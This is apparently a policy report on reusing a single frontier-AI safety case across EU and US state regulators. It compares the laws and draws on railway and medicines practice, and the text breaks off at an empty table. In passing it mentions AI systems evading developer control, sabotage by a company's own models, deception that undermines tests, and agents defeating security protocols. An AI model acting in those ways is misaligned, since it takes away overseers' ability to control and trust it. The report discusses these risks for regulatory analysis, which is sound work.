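# Using one safety case for a frontier AI model with several regulators

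## Safety cases and the idea of reusing them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, often to persuade a regulator before a plant or line opens. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to apply the method to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several US state laws define these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

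Developers of frontier AI models answer to more than one government. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against them on 2 August 2026, as Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), and several US states have their own laws. Much of what developers file with these authorities overlaps, so a developer has a reason to write its argument once and file it everywhere. The risk is that any mistake in the argument would then reach every regulator.

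### A very small safety case

Suppose a company wants to offer a modest chatbot to the public through its website but worries that an amateur might use the chatbot to black out a regional power grid. The safety case could be very short. Its top claim is that the chatbot, offered through this website, does not give an amateur enough help to cause a blackout.

Two sub-claims support the top claim. One is that the chatbot cannot carry out the attack itself. The evidence is a test in which the chatbot made 200 attempts on a simulated grid network and never got past the second of ten steps. The other is that the chatbot cannot teach an amateur to carry out the attack. The evidence is a trial with 60 volunteers, in which those who had the chatbot got no further than those who had only a search engine. The argument linking the sub-claims to the top claim is that an amateur can either hand the job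 to a chatbot or learn the job from it, so if both routes fail, the chatbot is no help.

That reasoning is wrong, because an amateur could also have the chatbot write emails that trick a grid engineer into giving up a password. The top claim would then be false even if both tests were flawless and both sub-claims were true. A reviewer who checked only the test results would miss the error, which is in the step from the sub-claims to the top claim.

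Real cases have the same parts. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into the objectives a system must meet to count as safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. They sketch a safety case for an imaginary trillion-parameter model that anyone can use with a free online account. The objective is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tried, because it stays under a set of capability "red lines". The evidence includes test results, a report from outside testers who attacked the model, and a record of how experts chose the red lines. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that the sketch is good enough for a real system.

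A number like that is an acceptance criterion, the level of risk or the condition that a regulator or developer treats as safe enough. Testing can't directly show that a system meets it. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance is below one in ten million would take about 30 million years of uneventful operation. The developer therefore has to argue that the system meets the criterion, and by default the system counts as unsafe if the argument isn't convincing. Martino Lena argues that companies in Europe still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose that these were their own choices.

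### From reactors to language models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The traditional approach in such industries was prescriptive, meaning that companies followed specific design rules and were considered safe if they did. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s brought this approach into question, because the rules did not push companies to look at the safety of their systems as a whole. HSJ, a British health-service magazine, cites the 1988 explosion of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, which killed 167 people, as an example of what prescriptive regulation failed to prevent. Regulations of 1992 then required offshore operators to produce safety cases. *Preventing avoidable harm* (2013) reports that privatisation further encouraged their use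 on the railways. In aviation, Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram that links claims to evidence.

Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly believe they do, and some critics think they produce false assurance. The Health Foundation (2012), in *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, called them accepted best practice in Britain's safety-critical industries, but warned that they can become a paper exercise or be written by the wrong people.

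Safety cases moved quickly into frontier AI in 2024. In March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) set out four ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe: it lacks the ability, strong controls prevent it, it could do harm but can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. In August the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, announced a research programme in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), which took its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard. In October the paper by Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed that regulators as well as companies use safety cases. In November AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities.

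Nobody claimed to have a complete safety case for a very advanced model. AISI wrote in August 2024 that it was not yet possible to build one for models much stronger than those of the day. Half a year later, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) still listed open problems that included how to word the top claim and how far arguments and tests generalise. The problem of generalisation is close to the problem of reuse.

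As of late 2026, safety cases have plenty of support, but Britain, where the method began, has no law requiring them or anything similar for frontier AI. In September OpenAI wrote, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Bu (2026) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under OpenAI's guidelines, another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, that AISI is not a regulator, and that safety evidence before release is one of ten gaps.

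Some safety engineers think the AI field has adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that test flights are only one part of the case for it. AI safety cases have mostly relied on testing whether a finished model misbehaves shortly before release. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this objection because they connect the safety argument to training. The objection also matters for reuse, because a safety case based mostly on final tests is easier to share among regulators than one tied to years of design decisions, but it gives each regulator less to examine.

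### Frameworks, system cards and checklists

AI companies publish several other documents that resemble safety cases, including safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company-wide policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, whereas a safety case concerns one system. At least 12 companies had a framework by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A framework might require extra safeguards for any model that scores above a set threshold on a biology test. The safety case for a particular model could then start by showing that it scores below the threshold, but Buhl and colleagues insist that the case must also explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough.

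A system card accompanies the release of a model and describes what the developer tested and found. Anthropic's system cards assess, among other things, which dangerous abilities a model has. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) also weighs safeguards and security, and reaches an overall judgment for each threat; for sabotage by Anthropic's own models, the judgment is "very low but not negligible". The sabotage chapter even proceeds by numbered claims, but the report covers all of Anthropic's models and activities together, so it is not a safety case for any one system. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a single model, and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons it moves from a threat model through capability assessments and outside testing to a conclusion.

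A checklist records that people took certain steps, such as running tests, hiring outside attackers and securing the model's weights. The system can still be dangerous after they complete every step. A safety case has to argue that the system is safe, and the completed steps are only evidence for that argument.

### Accepting someone else's assessment

Governments have long had ways to avoid repeating each other's checks, and each way commits them to something different.

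Conformity assessment is testing, inspection, audit or certification that shows whether something meets stated requirements. In a car's regular roadworthiness test, for example, a mechanic checks the brakes and lights against a published list. In accreditation, a third party formally confirms that the laboratory, auditor or certifier doing this work is competent and impartial. A national accreditation body that inspects a drinking-water laboratory checks its staff, instruments and methods, but does not test the water.

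Both fit a car better than they fit a safety case. The mechanic has a list, but someone reviewing a safety case has to judge whether an argument is good rather than work through a list. In the blackout example, a government could accredit the laboratory that ran the 200 attempts and certify that the tests followed a standard, but neither step would close the route through the engineer's inbox.

Mutual recognition is an agreement in which each side accepts the other's assessments as if they were its own. EU countries treat driving licences this way, so a Finn can drive in Portugal without taking a Portuguese driving test. Reliance requires less trust, because a regulator gives weight to another's assessment but makes its own decision and stays responsible for it, much as a surgeon reads a scan report from another hospital and then decides whether to operate.

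The World Health Organization distinguished recognition from reliance in its 2021 guidance on good reliance practices for medicines regulators. Recognition means accepting another regulator's decision, while a regulator that relies on another's work takes it into account but remains independent and accountable for its own decision.

Equivalence is a finding by one authority that another's rules protect as well as its own, so that complying with the other's rules is enough. Similarly, a university may decide that a foreign school-leaving exam is as demanding as the domestic one, and then admit applicants who have passed it without reviewing the syllabus again.

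### Another regulator, another model, a later version

Reusing a safety case can mean quite different things. A developer may take the case for a model to another regulator. The model and tests stay the same, but the law changes, and with it what counts as a catastrophe or an acceptable risk. Suppose a second regulator worries about power cuts at single hospitals. The evidence in the blackout case is as good as before, but the top claim does not cover that risk.

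Anthropic and OpenAI have taken different approaches to meeting several regulators' requirements with their broader safety documents. Anthropic writes that its *Risk Report* may be used to meet some regulatory requirements and that separate documents will cover the rest. The report uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves California's statutory definition to a separate compliance framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains in a single public document how the company's practices align with both California's law and the EU's code of practice. Both companies were writing about themselves as a whole, so neither example shows whether an argument about one model could also be used with several regulators.

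Reusing a safety case for another model means keeping the structure of the argument and applying it to a different system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) tries to make this routine with a reusable template of claims, arguments and evidence. Each model needs new evidence, and sometimes a new argument. For example, a case that depends on a chatbot failing at the third of ten steps on the simulated grid cannot be used for one that completes all ten. When AISI published its *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* in 2024, it warned that more capable systems will need more complex arguments, such as that safeguards prevent misuse, although some claims about what a model cannot do will usually remain.

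A safety case can also be reused for a later version of the same model without anyone deciding to do so. Developers keep improving prompts, tools and training after release, so the case can become outdated even if the product's name stays the same. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues therefore includes a margin for one year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and for further training on the order of a tenth of the original compute. Once the model has used up this margin, the developer must write a new case. Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 4.6's continuity with its earlier models as evidence against the kind of deception that would undermine its tests. This saves work as long as the new model resembles the old ones.

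Unlike other kinds of reuse, taking a case to another regulator requires governments to decide how far to trust each other's reading of it. It is unclear whether one argument can satisfy several regulators when each has its own definitions and its own idea of what is safe enough. Reuse could also either strengthen or weaken scrutiny. If five regulators read the blackout case, one of them may think of the trick emails that the developer missed, but each may also assume that another has already checked.

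## What governments require from frontier developers

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have binding rules for frontier models. Each requires some of the parts a developer would need for a safety case, although no government requires a developer to file one under that name. All four let the developer propose its own acceptance criterion, so a single argument can currently cover most of what they require. That could change in 2027, when California may start setting standards itself.

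### The European Union

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission can also designate other models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

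In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that details how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a company to have a safety framework and to write a model report for each model. The company must give the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of adopting it. The model report is due by the day of release, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

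The model report is the closest thing to a safety case in any of these regimes. In it, the developer must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, explain its safety margins, and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report also covers tests, safeguards and any outside evaluations. A developer that finds the risks unacceptable may not release the model. Some duties are lighter for models that resemble earlier ones.

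Every developer that signed the Code must assess four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, the developer normally defines tiers of measurable capability and must include at least one that the model has not reached. A biology tier might begin where a model can guide a novice through work that normally requires a trained virologist. The developer chooses the tiers but must explain to the AI Office why they keep the risk acceptable.

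The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, carry out its own evaluation of a model, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California, New York and Illinois

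The three American laws share most of their text. The original is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the main duties in the Illinois law start a year later.

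All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

The laws also define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. Illinois defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to more than $1 billion in property damage or to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or something that would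 be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Information that anyone could find elsewhere doesn't count, nor does a fall in share value.

The wording of the American definition could exclude even a blackout that cost billions. An amateur who directs a chatbot through an attack on a power grid is arguably supervising it, and a chatbot that only teaches the amateur does not carry out the attack itself. The European Code covers models that enable large cyberattacks, including attacks by people. If a developer copied the American definition into the top claim of its safety case, the case could leave out most of what the AI Office needs to know about power grids.

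The hypothetical safety case by Buhl and colleagues limits the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. It would not cover an incident that killed 60, which would count as a catastrophe in all three states.

#### What a large developer files

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of the model's weights, and risks from the developer's own use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

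The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card with the same information also meets the requirement. About every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

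New York and Illinois copied this arrangement with small changes. California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the ten subjects. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the developer to describe "in detail how" it "handles" them. No court has decided whether "handles" requires more than "approaches", but a careful company would write its framework to meet New York's wording and post the same framework in California. Illinois kept "approaches" but requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable. New York's regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, can also make rules that add to what developers must report or publish.

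New York and Illinois also require a statement naming the company's owners and a contact person. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without this statement, and the penalty is $1,000 a day. These statements are unrelated to model safety, and a company can attach them to any document.

Incident reports are harder to standardise. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. All three states require a warning within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The European Code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. The rules also differ on which incidents developers must report. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would have to report the theft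 within five days under the European Code, but not under the three states' laws, which don't count such a theft as a critical safety incident.

Lawyers already expect developers to reuse documents they wrote for other states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers preparing for Illinois's requirements to review the frameworks and transparency reports they wrote for California or New York.

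| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same thresholds as California |
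| Which harms count | Mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and other systemic risks the developer identifies | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind | Same as California | Same as California |
| Who sets the acceptance criterion | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | The developer | The developer | The developer |
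| Main documents | Framework and full model report | Framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risk | Same as California, plus ownership statement | Same as New York, plus yearly audit report |
| When | Framework within five business days of adoption; model report normally by release | Transparency report by release; internal-use summaries about every three months | California's schedule, from 1 January 2027; ownership statement every two years | Transparency reports and yearly ownership statement from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
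| Incident deadline | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Who sees it | AI Office sees both documents; the public sees summaries where needed | Public sees framework and transparency report; Office of Emergency Services sees internal-use summaries | Public, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Public, the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
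| What the developer may redact | Nothing from the AI Office's copy, unless national security law requires it; trade secrets and security details from public summaries | Trade secrets and matters of cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance, with reasons | Same as California | Same as California |

### Other governments

In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 asks companies to give the federal government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. By October the administration had not published the framework it was using. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore could not tell which models the framework covers, or whether it bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If the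 framework does bar sharing, a developer could still send its safety case to the EU's AI Office, but the office might not be able to test the model.

Britain has no comparable legal duty. Japan's AI law of 2025 requires companies to cooperate with government policy but has no penalties.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes further. It requires developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and send the results to the science ministry. The government promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year. A developer could probably take most of this filing from its American or European documents.

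In China, companies that offer chatbots to the public must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The state sets the pass mark. Under technical requirements from 2024, at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. But the test mostly covers illegal and politically forbidden content, so a safety case about bioweapons or power grids would hardly help a developer pass it.

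### Summaries without an argument

A developer that complies with SB 53 publishes information about three of the four parts that Buhl and colleagues expect in a safety case. The developer's framework contains thresholds, which can serve as objectives. The transparency report summarises the evidence and gives the intended uses and restrictions, which are part of the scope. But the law doesn't require the developer to write down the argument that connects the test results to the conclusion that this model is safe enough.

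In the blackout case, the company could publish a summary of the 200 failed attacks and the trial with 60 volunteers, name the laboratory that ran the tests, and say that the chatbot is for ordinary customers. It would not have to state its mistaken claim that an amateur can only hand over the job or learn it. Without that claim in the summary, a reader in the Office of Emergency Services is less likely to notice that a chatbot could also write the trick emails.

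The European Code does require an argument, because the developer has to justify why the risks are acceptable. So it makes sense to write the European model report first and shorten it for the states. A developer that started with the state documents would have to add the reasoning later, possibly after it had already decided to release the model. The European report won't contain everything the states require, though. It mainly covers a model that is going on the market, while California's regular summaries cover the company's internal use of its models.

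The regulators would also see different amounts of the same case. If a company filed one safety case with four governments, the AI Office could be the only regulator to read the whole argument, because it gets the model report with almost no redactions. California gets whatever the developer publishes. If the developer removes a passage to protect a trade secret, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require it to send the original to the state. In Illinois, an auditor will have access to the unredacted documents from 2028.

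A company that publishes its safety case takes on some legal risk. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest mistake, like the one about the emails, would probably fall under the exception. A company that knew about the emails and left them out would risk breaking the law in every state where it had published the case.

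### Who decides what is safe enough

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion describe only how bad an incident has to be. They are not acceptance criteria, because none of the three states has set a limit on how likely such an incident may be. One developer might accept a yearly chance of one in a thousand, and another a chance of one in ten million. Both could comply if each published an accurate framework and followed it, even though the first would be accepting 10,000 times as much risk.

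Legislators deliberately let developers design their own safety plans. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for these plans. Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and the government checks their claims. Most large developers had voluntarily published frameworks before SB 53 became law. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the more ambitious state bills failed, and the ones that passed were modest and mirrored what the industry was already doing.

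One document is enough under such rules because developers set their own limits. The rules resemble a traffic law that lets drivers choose their own speed limits, as long as they display them in the windscreen and keep to them. A single sign would satisfy the police in every state. Officers could check that the sign was legible and that the driver kept to the limit, but they could not object that 120 miles per hour was too fast. In Europe, the driver would still propose the limit, but an officer would also ask why that speed was safe on this road and, since August 2026, could stop the car if the answer was poor.

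Developers do have to keep the promises they make. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The penalties also give developers a reason to promise little. It's much harder for the Attorney General to prove that a company broke a promise to take appropriate precautions than a promise never to release a model that completes more than two steps of a simulated attack.

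Developers have less room to be vague under the European Code, because their risk tiers must be measurable and the AI Office can question them. A developer that uses the same framework everywhere might therefore make more precise commitments to American readers than American law requires. It might instead publish a vaguer summary and give the precise version only to the AI Office.

### If California set the standard

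In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's AI laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to use AI to create bioweapons, and AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), gives its main recommendations. Under these recommendations, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

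Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on the report, complained that the cafeteria at an AI company gets more oversight than its models. The comparison works well for standards in particular, because health inspectors enforce a limit on fridge temperature that the cook doesn't choose.

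How much a state standard would complicate reuse depends on the kind of standard. If California barred public chatbots from getting past the fourth of ten steps on a simulated power grid, the blackout case would need almost no changes, because its chatbot never got past the second. If New York then set the limit at the third step, the company could write the case to New York's standard and file it in both states. Standards that differ only in strictness are easy to handle this way.

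Using one safety case would be much harder if states limited different things. California might limit how many steps the chatbot completes, while another state might limit how much a volunteer learns from it. The company would then need both kinds of evidence and an argument for each. If a state instead set a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe, the company would have to argue from its test results that the probability was below that maximum. It might then have one body of evidence supporting several different arguments.

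The European model report and California's current transparency report are both due at release. If independent testers had to check a model during training, the company would need some version of its safety case earlier, before it knew what the finished model could do. Some of the proposed powers would apply regardless of the safety case. For example, a government could cap a developer's automated research even if the developer had an excellent case that the research was safe.

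Fixed standards can become outdated. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, but waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. A pass mark for a particular test could need updating even sooner.

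Even a weak public standard would give regulators something to hold every company to, which they lack now. New York and Illinois borrowed most of SB 53, and if they borrowed California's standards too, a company could again write one argument for all three states. Newsom wants Congress and the president to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. The federal government instead wants what CSIS describes as a national framework that could override the patchwork of state laws.

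The proposals are still recommendations, so a developer in California can choose its own limit until a bill passes. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

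## Which parts of a safety argument carry over between jurisdictions

Test evidence is the easiest part of a safety case to reuse in another jurisdiction, although different laboratories can get different results from the same model. The top-level claims are the hardest, because they contain words such as "catastrophe" and "acceptable" that governments define differently or leave the developer to define. A developer can often reuse the reasoning that connects the evidence to these claims, as long as it has written down what each step depends on.

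### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often write safety cases in a notation called claims-arguments-evidence, which labels each part of a case. In the blackout case, "the chatbot cannot carry out the attack itself" is a claim, the record of failed attempts is evidence, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the top claim.

It is easy to leave out the argument that links the evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues point to AISI's 2024 template for hacking abilities, in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. This omission is a bigger problem with several regulators than with one. A second regulator with its own definition of a cyberattack couldn't tell whether the evidence still supported the claim, because nobody had written down why it did originally.

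Engineers split large safety cases into modules that different teams can write and different reviewers can check. Each module needs an interface that states what the module guarantees and what it assumes, which software engineers call a contract. McGeorge and Glomsrud, of the certification company DNV, proposed using contracts in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) because cases for complex systems easily become too difficult to write and maintain. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) requires each module to justify that the system meets the safety requirements in that module's contract.

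A module about a chatbot's safeguards might guarantee that fewer than one in 200 attempts to get help with a serious cyberattack succeed. It might assume that people can use the model only through the company's own app, that the company keeps conversations for 90 days to spot repeated attempts, and that nobody has stolen the model. A regulator could then accept the guarantee without going through the tests again if the assumptions were true in its territory. If a partner company in Illinois offered the model without the app, the guarantee would no longer hold.

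Interfaces also show what to recheck after a change. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents, gives the example of a payment provider that changes its access policy. An engineer can trace that policy through the safety case to every contract that relies on it. A company could do the same when a government changes a definition, and revise only the claims that used the old one.

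### Templates with blanks

A template is a prepared argument structure with blanks to fill in for a particular system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by researchers at CSIRO (Australia's national science agency) and the University of Ottawa, offers a set of templates based on a review of 112 studies. Each template combines a type of claim with suitable arguments and kinds of evidence.

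Some types of safety claim carry over between jurisdictions more easily than others. An absolute claim is that a system is acceptably safe for some purpose, so it depends on what a government finds acceptable. A marginal claim is that the system is at least as safe as something else, such as the previous version. A constrained claim holds only under stated conditions, for example that the system handles only text and that only employees use it. A capability-limited claim is that the system cannot do something, perhaps because it has no internet access. This last claim needs no rewriting because the system's lack of internet access is the same in every country.

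The researchers also describe four patterns, which are reusable pieces of reasoning for common problems. One deals with hazards that developers discover only through testing, and another with systems that keep changing after release. A third is for systems that developers can only compare with what came before, because nobody knows the right answers. The last covers systems that must meet several safety thresholds at once, and it comes closest to the problem of satisfying several regulators.

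In that pattern, the top claim is that the system meets a list of thresholds in a stated setting. The developer ties each threshold to something measurable, decides in advance how to combine the results, and justifies which threshold takes priority if two conflict. This works well inside one company, but the priority step fails with several regulators. A developer has to meet both the Illinois threshold and the European one, and can't justify missing the first by giving priority to the second.

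The team tried the pattern for comparisons on a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Two people normally score each bid, but an AI model replaced one of them for 200 synthetic bids. The human pairs were inconsistent in 3.0% of cases and the human-AI pairs in 2.8%, so the team concluded that the new process was no worse. The difference is less than half a bid in 200, and agreement between two reviewers doesn't show that their scores are correct.

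The trial is more useful for an argument the team left out. A marginal claim needs to explain why the old process is a fair standard, but the team skipped this because procurement policy had already accepted scoring by two people. A government that had never accepted two-person scoring, or had found it corrupt, would need that explanation before the 2.8% meant anything.

*A Structured Approach* gives three reasons why it is hard to set up one template for several governments: their regulatory philosophies differ, they expect different evidence and levels of assurance, and broad legal language is difficult to turn into claims that someone can check. For example, the American definition of catastrophic risk includes the phrase "no meaningful human oversight". Two companies using the same template could disagree about whether a criminal who starts an AI agent and checks on it once an hour is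 providing meaningful oversight, and no court has ruled on the question.

The paper proposes modules that a developer can switch on and adapt for each jurisdiction, but it leaves building them to future work, along with a method for translating laws into measurable claims. Developers can use its templates to write a safety case, but they still have to work out what to change between the EU and California.

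### Railways share a conclusion

Railways have had a working way to decide which parts of a safety argument carry over for decades. *EN 50129* (2003), the European standard for electronic signalling, already covered three levels, each with its own safety case: equipment that doesn't depend on any application, equipment for a class of applications, and systems for one specific application.

An axle counter is a device beside the track that counts wheels to check whether a whole train has passed. A generic product safety case shows that the counter counts reliably. A generic application safety case shows how such counters can control level crossings in general. A specific application safety case covers one crossing on one road, with its own traffic and train speeds. Each case comes with conditions that the next must show are met. For example, if the counter works only for trains below a certain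 speed, the engineers at the crossing have to show that no train there goes faster.

Railway authorities accept each other's approvals of generic products and generic applications. The draft of the revised *EN 50129* (2026), from the European electrical standards body CENELEC, defines cross-acceptance as the status of a product that one authority has accepted and that is "acceptable to other authorities without the necessity for further assessment". *EN 50129* (2018) already limited cross-acceptance to the two generic categories, so a French approval of a specific crossing in Lyon doesn't count for one in Cork.

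Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, applies the same division. Under its *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case* (2021), an applicant can refer to generic safety cases to avoid repeating work, but only a case for the specific project can support acceptance. Every chapter must detail its constraints, dependencies and assumptions. If a heading seems irrelevant, the applicant must keep it and explain why it doesn't apply. AI regulators could easily copy that rule. A Californian annex would then need a heading for harmful manipulation, which the European Code covers, and a sentence on why the company had left that risk out.

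For AI, the generic product would be the model, the generic application would be the model offered as a public chatbot with certain safeguards, and the specific application would be that chatbot under California's definitions. The safety cases for the first two would form the common core, shared by every regulator, and the third would be the local annex. However, railway authorities can accept another country's conclusion about an axle counter because they all judge it against the same standard, and AI regulators don't have a common standard yet.

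### Medicines share a file

Medicines regulators agree on less, but many accept applications in the same layout. Regulators and drug companies from the EU, Japan and the United States agreed on this layout, the Common Technical Document, in 2000. Before then, companies applying to sell a medicine had to rearrange the same studies for each authority. Many other countries have since adopted it.

The application has five modules. Module 1 is regional and contains application forms, proposed labels and anything else the local authority requires. In Europe that includes a plan for managing the medicine's risks and an assessment of its effects on the environment. Modules 2 to 5 are common to all regions and contain summaries, manufacturing information, reports of laboratory and animal studies, and reports of studies in people. However, the manufacturing module ends with a section for regional information.

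The layout specifies where a company should put a study, but not which studies to run or how good the results must be. Two authorities can therefore read much the same evidence and disagree. In June 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration approved aducanumab, a medicine for Alzheimer's disease, because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Six months later, the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing it. The committee agreed that it removed amyloid, but found that nobody had established that this helped patients.

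The two authorities agreed on the evidence and on the lower-level claim about amyloid, but disagreed about the argument from there to the claim that the medicine helps patients. A shared file made the disagreement easy to locate, and a shared safety case would be useful for AI models for the same reason.

A developer could adopt the medicines approach now, because it only requires a common layout. The railway approach saves more work but needs governments to agree on a standard first.

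### One cyber-misuse case, three governments

Suppose a company releases a model that is good at hacking. Unlike the chatbot in the blackout case, this model could do real damage, so the company has to argue that its safeguards keep cyber misuse acceptably low. The model refuses dangerous requests, a second AI system checks conversations, and staff ban people who keep trying. The release is in 2028, when Illinois's audits have begun, and the laws are otherwise as they stand today.

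The company writes eight claims and sorts them by what has to change from one government to another. Shared claims use the same text for every government. Adjusted claims keep the same structure, but a definition, a calculation or an assumption changes. The company writes each local claim for a single government.

| Claim | Status | What changes |
|---|---|---|
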